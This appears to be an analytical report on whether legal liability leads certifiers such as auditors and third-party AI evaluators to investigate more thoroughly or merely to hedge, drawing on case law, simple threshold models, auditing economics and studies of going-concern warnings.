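# Does Liability Make Certifiers Investigate Better or Hedge More? Lessons for AI Evaluators

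## What certifiers' reports promise and what they disclaim

A certifier is anyone who examines something for other people and reports on it. Auditors examine company accounts, engineers examine dams, and rating agencies examine bonds. AI evaluators are a newer kind of certifier. They are organisations outside the developer that test an AI model or check the developer's safety practices. Much of their work concerns dangerous capabilities, which are model abilities that could enable severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological or cyber attack.

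Other people act on what certifiers report. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says developers see outside assessments as a way to confirm, or build confidence in, their safety claims. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which nine countries and the European Union produced through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI.

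A certifier's mistakes can harm people, and one obvious remedy is liability, which lets those people sue the certifier for compensation. With money at stake, the certifier might investigate harder, as intended. It could also investigate no harder but warn more readily or disclaim more, or it could investigate less or refuse the work. Which of these happens is a factual question, and some version of it has come up for auditors, doctors, rating agencies and dam inspectors.

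### Two reports on one model

Suppose that two evaluators test the same AI model, do the same work and get the same results. Both reports below are invented. The first evaluator writes:

> We tested whether version 4.1 of the model would give substantial help with a biological attack. Over twelve working days, three virologists asked it 180 questions with the developer's safety filters switched on. It gave useful help on 7 questions, all about steps that textbooks already describe. We did not test it with the filters off, because the developer refused. We also did not train it further. On an earlier version, such training raised the number of useful answers from 5 to 31. Our conclusion therefore does not cover a stolen copy, and it will no longer apply if the developer gives the model web search.

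The second evaluator writes:

> We performed a limited assessment of selected biological capabilities of the model. The science of evaluation is immature, and no set of tests can rule out all risks. Other methods might have produced different findings. The model may have dangerous capabilities that we did not observe. Nothing here is a guarantee of safety. We prepared this document for the developer alone and accept no responsibility to anyone else.

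Someone deciding whether to release the model would learn from the first report where danger might remain (a stolen copy, a version with web search). Everything in the second report is true, but they would learn almost nothing new from it.

The limits in the first report are calibrated caveats, meaning stated limits that give the reader true and specific information about the evidence. Those in the second are defensive caveats, which a certifier includes mainly to protect itself and would include whatever the evidence showed. Motive is hard to observe, so a practical way to distinguish the two is to imagine the same sentence in a report on another model. The figures 5 and 31 would be false there, while "No set of tests can rule out all risks" would fit a report on any model.

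The second report also reads as more cautious. Anyone who measured caution by counting hedges would rank it higher, even though both evaluators did the same work.

### Who can sue, and for what

The client can sue under its contract. Anyone else must normally show that the certifier owed them a duty of care, and English courts recognise that duty to few people when the loss is purely financial. In *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), a London casino wanted to know whether a gambler could cover £1.6 million. For discretion, it had an associated company ask the gambler's bank. The bank replied that he was trustworthy for that sum, although it held no account for him at the time. His cheques bounced and the casino lost £802,940. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank owed the casino no duty of care, because it had addressed the reference to the associated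 company and did not know that the casino existed.

This reflects an old worry, which the American judge Benjamin Cardozo described in 1931 as "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Under the English rule, a certifier owes a duty only if it knows who is likely to rely on its statement and for what kind of transaction. An evaluation summary on a developer's website is unlikely to meet that test, because anyone can use it for any purpose. Courts are usually readier to find a duty when the harm is bodily injury.

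Companies can also sue the evaluators who assess them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of leading AI companies, gives the example of an auditor who fears a lawsuit from a company whose share price fell after an honest but unfavourable report. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) adds that researchers who probe models risk legal threats or losing their access. Whether liability pushes an evaluator towards more warnings therefore depends partly on who is more likely to sue.

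What the person suing has to prove also matters. Under negligence, a certifier pays only if it was careless. English courts judge whether professionals were careless largely by what their profession does. Under the *Bolam* test, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies to AI developers, someone is not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. AI evaluators have few settled practices, so they would find it hard to know in advance what counts as careful enough. Under strict liability, the certifier pays whenever the harm occurs, however good its work was.

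### The parts of an assurance report

Accountants have worked out in great detail what these reports should contain. The usual template is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) wrote for checks on anything other than past financial accounts. Six parts of such a report bear on liability.

Scope is what the certifier agrees to examine, by which methods and for what period. In the first invented report, the evaluator examined version 4.1 with filters on, using 180 questions over twelve days. The criteria are the benchmarks for judging what is examined. The criterion in that report is "substantial help", which the evaluator should have defined. The conclusion is the certifier's judgment, and the level of assurance reflects how much work supports it. The remaining elements are the limits of the evidence and the permitted users, who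 are the people the certifier intends the report for. A certifier may restrict a report to named users, although the IAASB notes that omitting the restriction does not in itself create a legal duty to anyone.

Brundage and colleagues want AI audit reports to have much the same parts. They would also have auditors list what they left out and why, including any refusal of access by the developer. Such gaps are common, and listing them would let a report's caveats match what the audit left out. They also worry that a narrow scope can make an accurate audit misleading, as when an auditor correctly finds a company's flagship product well controlled but does not examine a riskier internal model.

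Certifiers offer two main levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the certifier does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states its conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the developer followed its safety policy in all material respects." The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of large online platforms, describes this as a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence. For limited assurance, the certifier does less work and states its conclusion negatively: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer broke its safety policy."

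Limited assurance ranges from raising the reader's confidence by just more than a trivial amount to falling just short of reasonable assurance. The label alone is therefore not very informative, and the IAASB requires the certifier to add a summary of the work and a statement that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Brundage and colleagues also use the term "limited assurance" for the lowest of the four levels they propose for AI audits. This level involves a few weeks to a few months of testing, mostly from outside the model, and they regard it as the highest level reached in current practice.

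A certifier can also report without giving any assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, it carries out steps agreed with the client and reports the factual results. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) contains a worked example in which the accountant obtains a list of 125 purchasing contracts, picks out the 37 worth more than $25,000 and checks whether at least three contractors bid for each. The accountant finds that 36 passed and that one, for $65,000, did not. Readers must judge for themselves whether the company buys its supplies properly and whether these were the right checks. The client confirms that the checks suit the purpose of the engagement, but the accountant makes no claim about that. An AI evaluator does something similar when it runs a benchmark the developer chose and reports the score.

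The model reports in that standard include a sentence that begins "Had we performed additional procedures, other matters might have come to our attention". The wording is the same in the example where the accountant found nothing wrong and in the one with the missing bids, so it doesn't depend on what the evidence showed. It may help a reader who mistakes the report for an audit. It became standard without any individual accountant deciding to hedge.

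Two further terms apply when the certifier runs into problems. A qualified opinion is a conclusion with a stated exception: "Except for the possible effects of the tests that the developer did not let us run, nothing has come to our attention…" A disclaimer of opinion is a statement that the certifier reaches no conclusion, because the gap in the evidence is too large to treat as an exception: "The developer gave us two days with a public chatbot. We express no conclusion on whether the model has dangerous capabilities." (ISAE 3000 calls these a "qualified conclusion" and a "disclaimer of conclusion".) The IAASB (2026) made narrow amendments to ISAE 3000 on the use of outside experts, which apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

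A disclaimer of liability is a different kind of disclaimer. The certifier may reach a firm conclusion but state that it accepts no legal responsibility for it, often to anyone except the client. The IAASB includes a disclaimer of liability on the last pages of its own standard, where it declines responsibility for loss to anyone who relies on the text, even if negligence caused the loss.

### A reference "without responsibility"

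The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, decided the leading case on the legal effect of such a statement, *Hedley Byrne v Heller*, in 1963. *Torts-Negligence-Inaccurate Statements of Financial Standing Intended to Be Relied Upon*, a comment in the *Alberta Law Review*, reprints the letter at the centre of the case.

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had to pay for the newspaper space and television time it booked for its client Easipower, so it wanted to know whether Easipower was financially sound. Its bank asked Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners. Heller's written answer began with a notice that it was for private use and "without responsibility on the part of the bank or its officials". It then called Easipower a respectable company, good for its ordinary business, and ended with the sentence "Your figures are larger than we are accustomed to see." The agency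 placed its orders, lost more than £17,000 when Easipower went into liquidation, and sued Heller.

The bank's short reference contains both kinds of caveat. The notice at the top could have appeared on any of the bank's references. The remark about the figures was specific to this inquiry and might have deterred a nervous reader.

The Lords found for the bank, but they also held that a person with special skill who gives information, knowing that someone else will rely on it, could owe them a duty of care even without a contract. Until then, someone who lost money through a careless statement generally needed a contract, a relationship of special trust, or proof of fraud. The American *Restatement of the Law of Torts* had contained a comparable rule since 1938, covering the "class of persons for whose guidance the information was supplied". But on Lord Devlin's reasoning, which the UK Supreme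 Court still treats as the clearest account of the case, the duty arises only when the speaker has voluntarily undertaken responsibility. A bank that disclaims responsibility at the top of the page has not undertaken it. The judgment therefore exposed certifiers to claims from strangers, but also allowed them to use a disclaimer as a defence.

The trial judge had found Heller negligent. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* disputes this, and notes that the inquirer had asked for the reference on the same "without responsibility" terms on which the bank gave it. The Lords did not have to settle the point, because the disclaimer was enough to decide the case. Disclaimers are valuable to certifiers largely because they can end a lawsuit before anyone examines the quality of the work, which protects sloppy certifiers as well as careful ones. A disclaimer takes only one line to write,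 which matters for how hard certifiers then work, though courts and legislatures have since refused to honour some disclaimers.

### Five responses, and a test

Lord Reid, another of the judges, described what a reasonable person in the bank's position could do. He could decline to answer. He could answer while making clear that he took no responsibility, or that he had not looked into the matter with much care. Or he could simply answer, and then he would owe care in doing so. Lord Reid left out one option, which is to give a gloomier answer on the same facts. With that added, a certifier facing liability has five responses:

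- More investigation. It tests for longer, hires better experts or insists on more access.
- A lower warning threshold. The threshold is how much evidence of danger the certifier needs before it warns, so a lower one produces more warnings from the same evidence.
- Protective wording, meaning defensive caveats and disclaimers of liability.
- Narrower scope: fewer questions, a shorter period, or agreed-upon procedures where the client once got assurance.
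- Refusal of work. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors, who have far less money than AI developers, may rationally decline the riskiest systems, where outside testing is worth most.

The last four can all be defensive assurance, meaning changes to a report or an engagement that reduce the certifier's legal exposure without improving detection. But they aren't always defensive, because under ISAE 3000 a certifier who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the conclusion, disclaim it or withdraw, and any of these may be the honest choice.

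Telling the cases apart requires counting two kinds of error. A miss clears something dangerous, and a false alarm warns about something safe. Accountants' vocabulary leans towards the first: the IAASB defines "engagement risk" as the risk of a wrong conclusion when the information really is misstated, which is a miss. The European Commission defines "audit risk" more broadly, as the risk of any inappropriate conclusion. Discrimination is how well an examination separates dangerous cases from safe ones, whatever the threshold for warning. Take 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, with invented figures:

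| | Dangerous models flagged (of 10) | Safe models flagged (of 90) | Warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before liability | 6 | 9 | 6 of 15 |
| After liability, lower threshold only | 8 | 22 | 8 of 30 |
| After liability, more investigation | 8 | 9 | 8 of 17 |

Misses fall from four to two in both of the bottom two rows, so counting misses cannot distinguish them. Lowering the threshold doesn't make the evaluator better at telling the models apart, and it makes each warning less informative. It may still be worthwhile if a miss is catastrophic and a false alarm only delays a release.

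The test for every case is therefore whether discrimination improved or only the report changed. A full answer must establish whether reports became more cautious, whether liability was the cause, and whether detection improved. The first is usually easy to establish by reading the reports. The second needs a comparison, ideally with certifiers whose liability stayed the same. The third requires finding out which of the things examined really were dangerous. For company failures, that takes about a year. It is harder for dams, which seldom collapse, and for AI models, where a dangerous capability that an evaluator missed may not come to light until somebody uses it.

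## How liability changes effort, verdicts and scope

Simple algebra shows how an evaluator facing liability could warn far more often without getting any better at finding danger, and when the evaluator would do better to investigate harder.

### A threshold for warning

Suppose an evaluator gives each AI model one score, such as how much the model helps volunteers with a dangerous task. Luck affects the scores. Safe models' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous models' scores follow the same distribution shifted up to a mean of d. The evaluator's discrimination is d. When d is 1.5, a randomly chosen dangerous model outscores a randomly chosen safe one 86% of the time.

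The evaluator warns about any model that scores above a threshold, c. A miss costs the evaluator L, which covers harm to its reputation as well as damages and legal fees, allowing for the chance that nobody sues. A false alarm costs it F. Most of F is the anger of a client who may sue or hire someone else next time. If a share p of all models is dangerous, the evaluator's expected cost per model is:

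p × L × (share of dangerous models missed) + (1 − p) × F × (share of safe models flagged)

To keep this as low as possible, the evaluator should warn whenever clearing the model would cost it more on average than warning. Dangerous models are e^(dx − d²/2) times as likely as safe ones to produce a score of x, which follows from the shape of the two curves. So the evaluator should warn if p × L × e^(dx − d²/2) is greater than (1 − p) × F. Taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

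c = d/2 + ln[(1 − p)F / (pL)] / d

The first term is the point midway between the two means. The second raises the threshold when false alarms do more harm than misses, and lowers it when they do less. A rise in L therefore moves the threshold but does not change d.

In this example, one model in ten is dangerous, d = 1.5 and F = 1, so every other cost is measured relative to the cost of one false alarm. L = 1 might describe an evaluator who can't be sued and risks only some embarrassment.

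| Cost of a miss (L) | Threshold (c) | Dangerous models caught | Safe models flagged | Flagged models that are dangerous | Cleared models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.21 | 24% | 1% | 66% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 0.68 | 79% | 25% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 100 | −0.86 | 99% | 80% | 12% | 0.5% |

The evaluator runs the same tests in all three rows. In the last row, a warning gives almost no information, because 12% of flagged models are dangerous, compared with 10% of all models. A clean report is much more trustworthy than it was when L was 1, since only about one cleared model in 190 is dangerous, down from one in 13.

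Auditors seem to warn more where they face more liability. *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (2013) found this for warnings that a struggling company might fail. The additional warnings could come from better detection, a lower threshold for issuing a warning, or both.

### When more caution is right

A lower threshold may be better for society. L and F are the evaluator's own losses, and society's may be very different. If society loses 100 from a miss and 1 from a false alarm, the same formula puts its best threshold at −0.86, even though about seven in eight warnings will be wrong.

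An evaluator with an L of 1 would keep its threshold at 2.21 and leave society with an expected loss of 7.64 per model. Raising L to 100 cuts that loss to 0.82 without any improvement in the tests. Better tests alone would achieve much less, since raising d to 2 with L still at 1 would only cut the loss to 5.41. The many warnings issued at the higher L prevent most of the harm here, although someone who saw only the warnings might call them defensive.

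Liability can also be set too high. If society loses 10 from a miss but the evaluator faces an L of 100, the expected loss is 0.73 per model. That is only slightly below the 0.77 that results when L is 1, and well above the 0.43 that the right threshold would give.

The case for caution also depends on someone acting on the warnings. A developer warned about four models in five may start ignoring the warnings and release the dangerous models along with the rest. The case supports only warnings that change a decision, because boilerplate that doesn't delay a release doesn't prevent any harm.

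*Auditors' Liability, Investments, and Capital Markets* (Deng, Melumad and Shibano, 2012) models a company that knows more about its prospects than the investors whose money it wants. In the model, greater auditor liability reduces audit failures and the cost of capital, but it also reduces profitable new investment. *An Analytical Study of Accounting Education, Audit Quality, and Legal Liability* (Chou, 2014) attributes the fall in investment to auditors becoming more conservative and so rejecting more projects from good firms. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed problem could do. Investors can lose no more than they put in, whereas a missed biological capability could lead to many deaths, so the case for a low threshold is probably stronger for AI evaluators than for auditors.

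### Investigating or hedging

So far the evaluator could only move its threshold. Suppose it can also improve its tests, by taking longer or hiring better experts, which raises d from 1.5 to 2. The table shows its expected cost per model in each case when it chooses the threshold that is best for itself.

| Situation | L | F | Cost with d = 1.5 | Cost with d = 2 | Saving from better tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
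| Little liability | 1 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| Liability | 10 | 1 | 0.430 | 0.301 | 0.129 |
| Liability, with a cheap caveat | 10 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| Liability, with a disclaimer that works | 1 | 1 | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.018 |

In the second row, the better tests catch 85% of dangerous models, up from 79%, and flag 17% of safe ones, down from 25%. The evaluator will do the extra work if it costs less than 0.129 per model. If it costs 0.05, liability has achieved its purpose, because an evaluator with an L of 1 would not have done it.

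The third row assumes that a vague caveat protects the evaluator in court as well as a real warning would, but bothers clients only a tenth as much. The evaluator then puts the caveat on most reports. Better tests are worth only 0.016 to it and cost 0.05, so it doesn't buy them. A disclaimer of liability leads to the same result by reducing L. If courts enforce the disclaimer enough to bring L back to 1, the evaluator has the same incentives as it did before anyone could sue.

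Hedging also reduces the evaluator's expected cost more than better testing does. The caveat or the disclaimer lowers it by about 0.34 or 0.35, more than two and a half times as much as the better tests, and takes a minute to write. Liability leads evaluators to investigate more when hedging is costly and investigation works. If nobody knows how to draw out a hidden capability, extra weeks of testing leave d at 1.5, and no amount of liability makes them worthwhile.

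More liability does not always lead to more investigation, either. With F at 1, the saving from better tests peaks at about 0.18 when L is around 40, then falls to 0.156 when L is 100 and only about 0.04 when L is 1,000. At that level, the evaluator flags more than nine in ten safe models even with the better tests, so it gains little from them.

Narrowing the scope can save an evaluator as much as improving its tests. Suppose half of the dangerous models are dangerous only in ways the evaluator has left out of its scope. Suppose also that these models score like safe ones on the tests it runs, and that nobody can sue it over them. With L at 10 and d still at 1.5, its expected cost falls from 0.430 to 0.300. The better tests would save the same amount, 0.129, but take more work. The evaluator would flag 63% of the models that are dangerous within its scope but only 12% of the others. This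 is one reason for rules that fix the scope or set a minimum amount of work.

Whether an evaluator refuses a job depends on the fee. Even with the best threshold, the expected cost of examining a model with d at 1.5 rises from 0.09 when L is 1 to 0.43 when L is 10 and 0.82 when L is 100. An evaluator that earns 0.5 before these costs would accept the job when L is 1 or 10 and refuse it when L is 100. But a client who badly needs the report might offer more, so assuming a fixed fee may overstate how likely refusal is.

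### What economic models of auditing add

Economists have studied auditor liability with formal models for decades, mostly to find out whether it makes auditors work harder. *The Theory of Auditing Economics* (Ye, 2023), a survey of this research, describes conditions in which greater liability does or does not increase effort. Ye leaves the effect of liability on what auditors report to future research, so the literature covers investigation better than hedging.

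The way economists build these models partly explains the gap. Bigus and Georgiou (2025), in *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias*, describe and extend an influential model from Schwartz's 1997 paper, *Legal Regimes, Audit Quality, and Investment*. In the model, a firm wants money for a project that pays off only if conditions turn out well. An auditor chooses how hard to work, which investors cannot observe, and reports whether conditions are good. It always recognises good conditions but sometimes mistakes bad ones for good, though less often the harder it works. Investors who lose money because of such a mistake can recover it from the auditor.

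Every error in this model is a miss. The auditor cannot protect itself by warning too often, so a larger penalty can affect only its effort. The model is therefore useful for studying how much effort liability produces when auditors cannot hedge, but not whether they would hedge if they could.

According to Chou, Schwartz also found that damages equal to investors' losses led them to overinvest, both under strict liability and under negligence with a vague standard of care. Investors have less reason to be careful if the auditor will cover their losses. Schwartz proposed another way of calculating damages that could bring investment to the right level. *Legal Damages and Auditor Efforts* (Thoman, 1996) also linked audit effectiveness to the damages auditors face.

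A 1999 model by Boritz and Zhang, summarised in the Journal of Accountancy's *The Auditor's Objectivity Vis-à-vis Material Misstatements* (2001), includes both false alarms and misses. A client who believes its accounts are right will object to a false alarm and press the auditor to do more work until the alarm is cleared. The auditor has a fixed budget, so it spends less on avoiding misses and lets them rise to the highest level that professional standards allow. Nearly all the resulting errors make the client look better than it is, so investors cannot expect them to average out across many companies.

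In the threshold calculation, such a client makes F large, which pushes the evaluator towards clearing models. Many AI evaluators also depend on the developer for fees or access, so their threshold may be too high before liability is introduced. Some of the extra warnings that liability produced would then correct for this.

#### The certifier's wealth

A certifier cannot pay more in damages than it owns. *Auditing Standards, Legal Liability, and Auditor Wealth* (Dye, 1993) models an audit market in which people who use the accounts can claim against the auditor's wealth if the audit turns out to be substandard. Clients pay for both the information in the audit and the value of that possible claim, so a rich auditor is selling something like insurance along with its opinion.

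For deterrence, L is capped at the evaluator's wealth. If an evaluator owns 5, a court judgment can cost it no more than 5, even after a disaster that cost thousands. The cap can also fall if wealth is moved out of claimants' reach. *Incorporation and the Audit Market* (Dye, 1995) studies what happens when auditors with unlimited personal liability are allowed to incorporate. The least wealthy leave the market or earn less, while the wealthiest incorporate and take wealth out of their companies. A small AI evaluator has little to lose even without doing this, so enormous liability on paper could do little to change its behaviour unless the law also required insurance or capital.

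#### Accepting or refusing a client

Auditors have long argued that heavy liability will force them to turn away risky clients. Laux and Newman (2009), in *Auditor Liability and Client Acceptance Decisions*, tested the logic of this argument with a model in which an entrepreneur needs money from investors and an auditor spends resources checking the entrepreneur before accepting the job. They split the legal environment into three parts: the chance that the auditor is sued and found liable after a failed audit, the damages it then pays investors, and its other litigation costs, such as lawyers' fees, penalties and lost reputation. Under what they call reasonable assumptions about the size of damages, increasing any of these raises both audit quality and the fee.

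Less obviously, higher damages reduce refusals. Investors who expect more compensation will finance the entrepreneur on better terms, and the entrepreneur can pass the savings to the auditor as a higher fee. This offsets the auditor's higher expected damages, so no one is worse off. Higher damages also induce a better audit, which makes the project more valuable, so the entrepreneur becomes more eager to attract an auditor and raises the fee further. The auditor then checks prospective clients more carefully and wrongly turns away fewer good ones.

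Other litigation costs have the opposite effect. Investors don't receive the money that goes to lawyers, so they don't offer better terms in return. Any increase in the auditor's fee is therefore a net cost to the entrepreneur, and refusals rise.

Laux and Newman find that auditors refuse the fewest clients when liability is moderate, and more when it is weak or strong, because a stricter legal regime increases both damages and other litigation costs.

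The triangle works because the people who would receive the damages are also financing the project. The victims of an AI-assisted attack would mostly be strangers to the AI's developer. They have not financed the developer, so they cannot offer it better terms, and it has no savings to pass on to the evaluator. Damages here behave more like lawyers' fees in the economic model, and evaluators' worries about having to refuse work are more plausible than auditors'.

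### A vague standard of care

A negligence rule works very well if the law demands the right amount of care and everyone knows exactly what that amount is. In the version of Schwartz's model that Bigus and Georgiou use, x units of effort cost x and leave a 1/(1 + x) chance that the auditor misses bad conditions. Suppose investors put in 100 and conditions are bad a quarter of the time. The best amount of effort is then 4, which leaves 5 in expected losses. If the law requires exactly 4, the auditor does 4 and never pays damages.

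Judges, however, know how things turned out, and hindsight makes a failure look easier to prevent than it was. If this bias is mild and the judge underestimates the auditor's effort by 3, the auditor has to spend 7 to be credited with the right amount, 4. It spends too much on effort because 7 is still less than the 9 it would otherwise spend on effort and expected damages. If the bias is severe and the judge underestimates by 6, satisfying the judge would cost 10, which is more than 9. The auditor therefore goes back to the right amount of effort and pays damages whenever it misses something, just as it would under strict liability.

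A cap on damages doesn't solve the problem. If the judge underestimated by 3 and damages were capped at 36, the auditor would cut its effort from 7 to 2. Auditors can also give up in the model in *Auditors' skill, auditing standards, litigation, and audit quality*, where auditors differ in skill and stricter auditing standards lead some of the less skilled to do worse audits.

When the standard is vague, auditors can't guarantee they will avoid liability, but working harder improves their odds. In an earlier paper that Chou summarises, Bigus found that risk-averse auditors may work harder to avoid the worst outcome, or may work less because they could be lucky and escape a lawsuit anyway. If damages are large enough, they tend to work too hard. Strict liability does not distort their effort in either direction.

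Courts that lack a clear legal standard often look to the profession's own. Schwartz (1998), in *Auditors' Liability, Vague Due Care, and Auditing Standards*, argues that this gives auditing standards their force, because a court would treat work below them as negligent. Vagueness in the law therefore lets auditors credibly commit to that minimum. She also concludes that models that assume a perfectly clear legal standard may have overstated how much effort liability induces. AI evaluators have few professional standards, so a vague duty of care would do less to help them make such a commitment.

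Vagueness can also affect verdicts, which the effort models leave out. Suppose a miss leads to damages of 20, and courts find an evaluator careless 50% of the time after ordinary work but 10% of the time after work that looks thorough. The expected damages from a miss, L, are then 10 after ordinary work and 2 after work that looks thorough. If the evaluator only adds paperwork and the tests don't improve, so that d stays at 1.5, its expected cost still falls by 0.27. Improving the tests as well, so that d rises to 2, would reduce the cost by only another 0.04.

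The paperwork also makes the evaluator less cautious. It now expects to pay less for misses, so it raises its threshold for flagging a model and catches 40% of dangerous models, down from 79%. Even with the better tests, it would catch 60%. Under strict liability with the same damages, paperwork would save the evaluator nothing and better tests would save it 0.16. It would then catch 92% of dangerous models, but would also flag 27% of safe ones.

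## Auditors' warnings of business failure

When auditors examine a company's accounts, they must also consider whether it will survive the coming year. If they have substantial doubt, they add a warning, called a going-concern opinion, to their report. An auditor either gives this warning or doesn't, so researchers can count warnings without judging how cautious a report sounds. They can also compare the warnings with whether each company survived the year.

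An auditor's warning is generally considered the first public signal of imminent failure that draws on fairly private information, according to *There's No Place Like Home*, a study of these opinions. Auditors have a lot of freedom in deciding when to give the warning. *Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives*, a working paper on American courts and auditors, notes that US auditing rules left "substantial doubt" undefined.

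Auditors who fail to warn that a client may go out of business risk lawsuits if it does, but a warning can harm both the client and the auditor. *Auditing Going Concern Uncertainty* (Geiger, Gold and Wallage, 2021), a review of 172 studies, notes that a warning may hasten a troubled client's collapse, and that clients that survive after a warning are significantly more likely to change auditors the next year. A failure to warn can be conspicuous, as when Deloitte issued a standard opinion on Sears, the American retailer, even though Sears's management had disclosed substantial doubt about the company's survival. Sears then went bankrupt, according to Portland State University's *New Study Highlights Practical Implications of ASC 205-40 for Auditors*.

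### How often the warnings are right

*Does Litigation Experience Improve Audit Partners' Audit Quality?* (Chang, 2026) gives unusually full figures for both errors. It covers public companies in Taiwan from 1999 to 2023 that showed at least one sign of financial trouble, such as a loss or a shortage of working capital. Each company counts once for every year it showed such a sign.

| | Auditor warned | Auditor did not warn | Total |
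|---|---|---|---|
| Went bankrupt the next year | 101 | 132 | 233 |
| Survived the next year | 780 | 27,108 | 27,888 |

Auditors missed 57% of the bankruptcies and gave false alarms to about 3% of the survivors. Because far more companies survived than went bankrupt, these false alarms made up 780 of the 881 warnings. The warnings were still informative, since 11% of the companies that received one failed within the year, compared with 0.5% of the others.

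American auditors seem to have missed a similar share. *Who Got Sued?* (Palmrose, 1997) examined 655 public companies that went bankrupt between 1972 and 1992. Its figures imply that a little over half had received a modified report, one with a going-concern warning or some other reservation, on their last accounts before the bankruptcy or a lawsuit.

"Miss" and "false alarm" are slightly unfair terms. Geiger, Gold and Wallage stress that professional standards have never required auditors to predict which companies will fail, only to report substantial doubt. If an auditor warns about ten companies that each have a 30% chance of failing, about seven will survive, and all ten warnings may have been justified. A warning can also cause a company to fail, in which case a false alarm can be counted as a correct prediction. These problems matter less for comparisons over time or between places,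 provided that they stay roughly constant.

### When liability fell

In 1995 the US Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which made it harder for investors to bring class actions against auditors. The Act also limited many damage awards to the auditor's own share of the blame. Before then, an auditor might also have had to pay a bankrupt client's share. If liability had been making auditors warn of business failure, they should have warned less after 1995.

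*The 1995 Reform Act and Auditor Litigation* (Geiger, 2001) summarises a study by Geiger and K. Raghunandan of 383 public companies that filed for bankruptcy between 1991 and 1998. After the Act, which limited auditors' liability, auditors were less likely to have warned that these companies might fail, even when the researchers controlled for financial stress, size, default and delays in reporting and filing. The fall was concentrated among companies with low levels of stress, where auditors had more leeway than they did with companies in obvious trouble. The Act also wrote the duty to evaluate going-concern problems into federal law, which on its own should have encouraged more warnings.

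*Auditor decision-making in different litigation environments* (Geiger, Raghunandan and Rama, 2006) extended the work to 694 financially stressed companies that entered bankruptcy between 1991 and 2001. Warnings again fell after the Act, most of all at the Big 6, the six largest accounting firms at the time. Those firms had the most wealth for investors to sue for, so they had the most to gain from the reform.

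Every company in these two samples went bankrupt, so the samples can show that misses rose but not what happened to false alarms. *Going-concern opinions in the "New" legal environment* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2002) covers 1,871 companies under financial stress, whether or not they later failed. Warnings were less likely in 1996–97 than in 1992–93, and even less likely in 1999–2000. If most American warnings also go to companies that survive, a general fall in warnings almost certainly means fewer false alarms. A higher warning threshold would produce both more misses and fewer false alarms.

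The Act may not have caused all of this. The late 1990s were boom years, when a weak company could raise money more easily than its accounts would suggest, so auditors may have had good reason to worry less. The further fall by 1999–2000 came several years after the Act took effect. Auditors may have needed time to learn how much safer they were, or something else may have made them less cautious.

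Comparing states deals with most of this problem. Third parties such as banks often sue auditors under state law, and states differ in who can sue for negligence and in how courts divide damages between defendants. In *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans used two sudden changes, in California in 1992 and New Jersey in 1995, that sharply restricted auditors' liability to third parties. They compared the change in warnings to struggling companies in those two states with the change among similar companies elsewhere. A national boom would have affected both groups, so its effect should largely cancel out. Warnings in California and New Jersey fell significantly relative to those elsewhere.

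This is probably the best evidence that liability itself changes how often auditors warn. It is much weaker evidence about detection because, as Chang points out, the study measured how often auditors warned, not whether the warnings were right.

Warnings can also rise for reasons mostly unrelated to who can sue. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which increased auditors' responsibilities. *Auditor Conservatism after Enron* found that, among 565 companies that went bankrupt, the share with a prior warning rose sharply from 2000–2001 to 2002–2003. According to Chang's review of the research, bankruptcies without a prior warning later gradually returned to their level before the Act. Since the Act remained in force, much of the temporary caution may have come from the scandal and the publicity.

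### Courts that favour investors

*Federal Judge Ideology and the Converging Reporting Incentives* comes closer to separating better detection from a lower threshold for issuing warnings. Most investor lawsuits against auditors go to federal courts, and appeals go to one of 12 regional circuits, each of which randomly assigns three judges to a case. The working paper measures litigation risk in a circuit by the chance that Democratic presidents appointed at least two of the three. In support of this measure, an earlier study by Hui, Li and Huang (2018) found that companies in circuits where this chance was higher were more likely to be sued. Judges there also dismissed fewer cases, and settlements were larger.

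Where the risk was higher, smaller accounting firms gave significantly more warnings to struggling companies. The Big 4, the largest firms left after mergers and the end of Arthur Andersen, did not. False alarms also rose significantly at the smaller firms and stayed level at the Big 4. Misses did not differ significantly between the two groups at any level of risk. If the smaller firms' extra warnings had caught many more failing companies, their misses should have fallen relative to those of the Big 4. Bankruptcies are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but most of the extra warnings seem to result from a lower threshold for issuing them.

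Where the risk of litigation was low, the smaller firms warned less often than the Big 4 did about similar clients. The working paper suggests these firms worried about losing those clients. If so, liability was correcting a threshold for warning that had been too high, and some extra false alarms may have been worth accepting.

The studies disagree about which auditors respond most. The Reform Act changed the behaviour of the largest firms more, judges' politics changed only that of the smaller ones, and Anantharaman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two. The working paper includes a simple model that could account for part of this. An auditor warns if the client's chance of failure exceeds

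cost of a false alarm / (chance of a lawsuit after a miss × wealth at risk + cost of a false alarm)

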